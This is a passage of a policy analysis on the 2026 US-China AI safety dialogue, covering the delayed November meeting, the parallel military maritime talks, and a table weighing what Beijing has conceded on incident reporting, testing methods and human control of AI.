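The White House had promised another meeting of the dialogue by November, and Taiwanese media gave the date as 27 November. On 23 November, Brookings hosted an online discussion of how the two governments were moving ahead with the dialogue and the channel, according to its *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the meeting had taken place, and there was no public list of participants or results.

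A short silence is weak evidence that no AI talks took place. Chinese and American defence officials held crisis communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a Chinese spokesman was still describing them ten days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). So an AI round held on 27 November could have gone unreported into the first week of December. But the Chinese navy announced separate maritime safety talks on the day they ended, so Beijing can publicise a meeting promptly when it wants to.

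The military talks are further along than the AI dialogue. The maritime group met twice in 2026, reviewed how the two forces had applied written rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on topics for 2027. The AI dialogue has no published rules to review. The maritime group is older and would be expected to have done more, but its work gives some idea of what a working AI dialogue would look like.

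China isn't always responsible for delays, either. The two militaries were trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had revealed after Xi's September visit. Progress was slow amid differing views within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). If the AI channel still lacks details, Washington may be part of the reason.

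The same report, published on 3 December, described Trump and Xi as days away from their fourth meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Florida. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that week that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China. His assurance matters for the AI talks because Chinese critics had described the slowdown proposal as an attempt to do that. The chip restrictions of 16 November make it harder for them to believe him.

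### What Beijing has given up

The table lists what China had accepted, or what Americans said it had accepted, by early December 2026.

| Commitment | Who has described it | Cost to Beijing so far | What would make it costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Both governments | Officials' time, and a possible means of protest against chip controls | Sending technical experts who answer detailed questions |
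| Incident channel | Mainly the White House and Bessent | None visible | A duty to report failures inside Chinese laboratories |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent, as an expectation | None visible | Showing which dangerous abilities China tests for, and which it doesn't |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent | None while it is unwritten | A rule strict enough to slow the Chinese military |
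| AI under human control | Xi, in Xinhua's reports | None | Any specific limit on what Chinese developers may build |

The dialogue is the only item for which Beijing has plausibly given anything up. Chinese officials continued it after 16 November, forgoing the chance to punish Washington for the new chip rules by walking out. The concession was small, and trade may explain it, but a government that saw the talks as purely for show might have found a walkout more useful.

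Beijing's conduct fits the influence reading well, because regular meetings with the United States confirm China's standing as the other AI superpower. It also fits a limited form of the concern reading, since the channel and the testing talks deal with dangers that Chinese standards drafters have described in detail. The talks lend little support to the slow-rivals reading, because nothing on the agenda Bessent described would delay an American model. They are compatible with the political-control reading if Beijing's main interest is in foreign cyberattacks, which the state security minister ranked second among his six AI risks.

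The exchange of testing methods is the item we are most likely to learn from, because it would give American specialists the kind of long technical conversation that Sheehan recommends. Officials who cared only about appearances would try to keep the conversation on principles.
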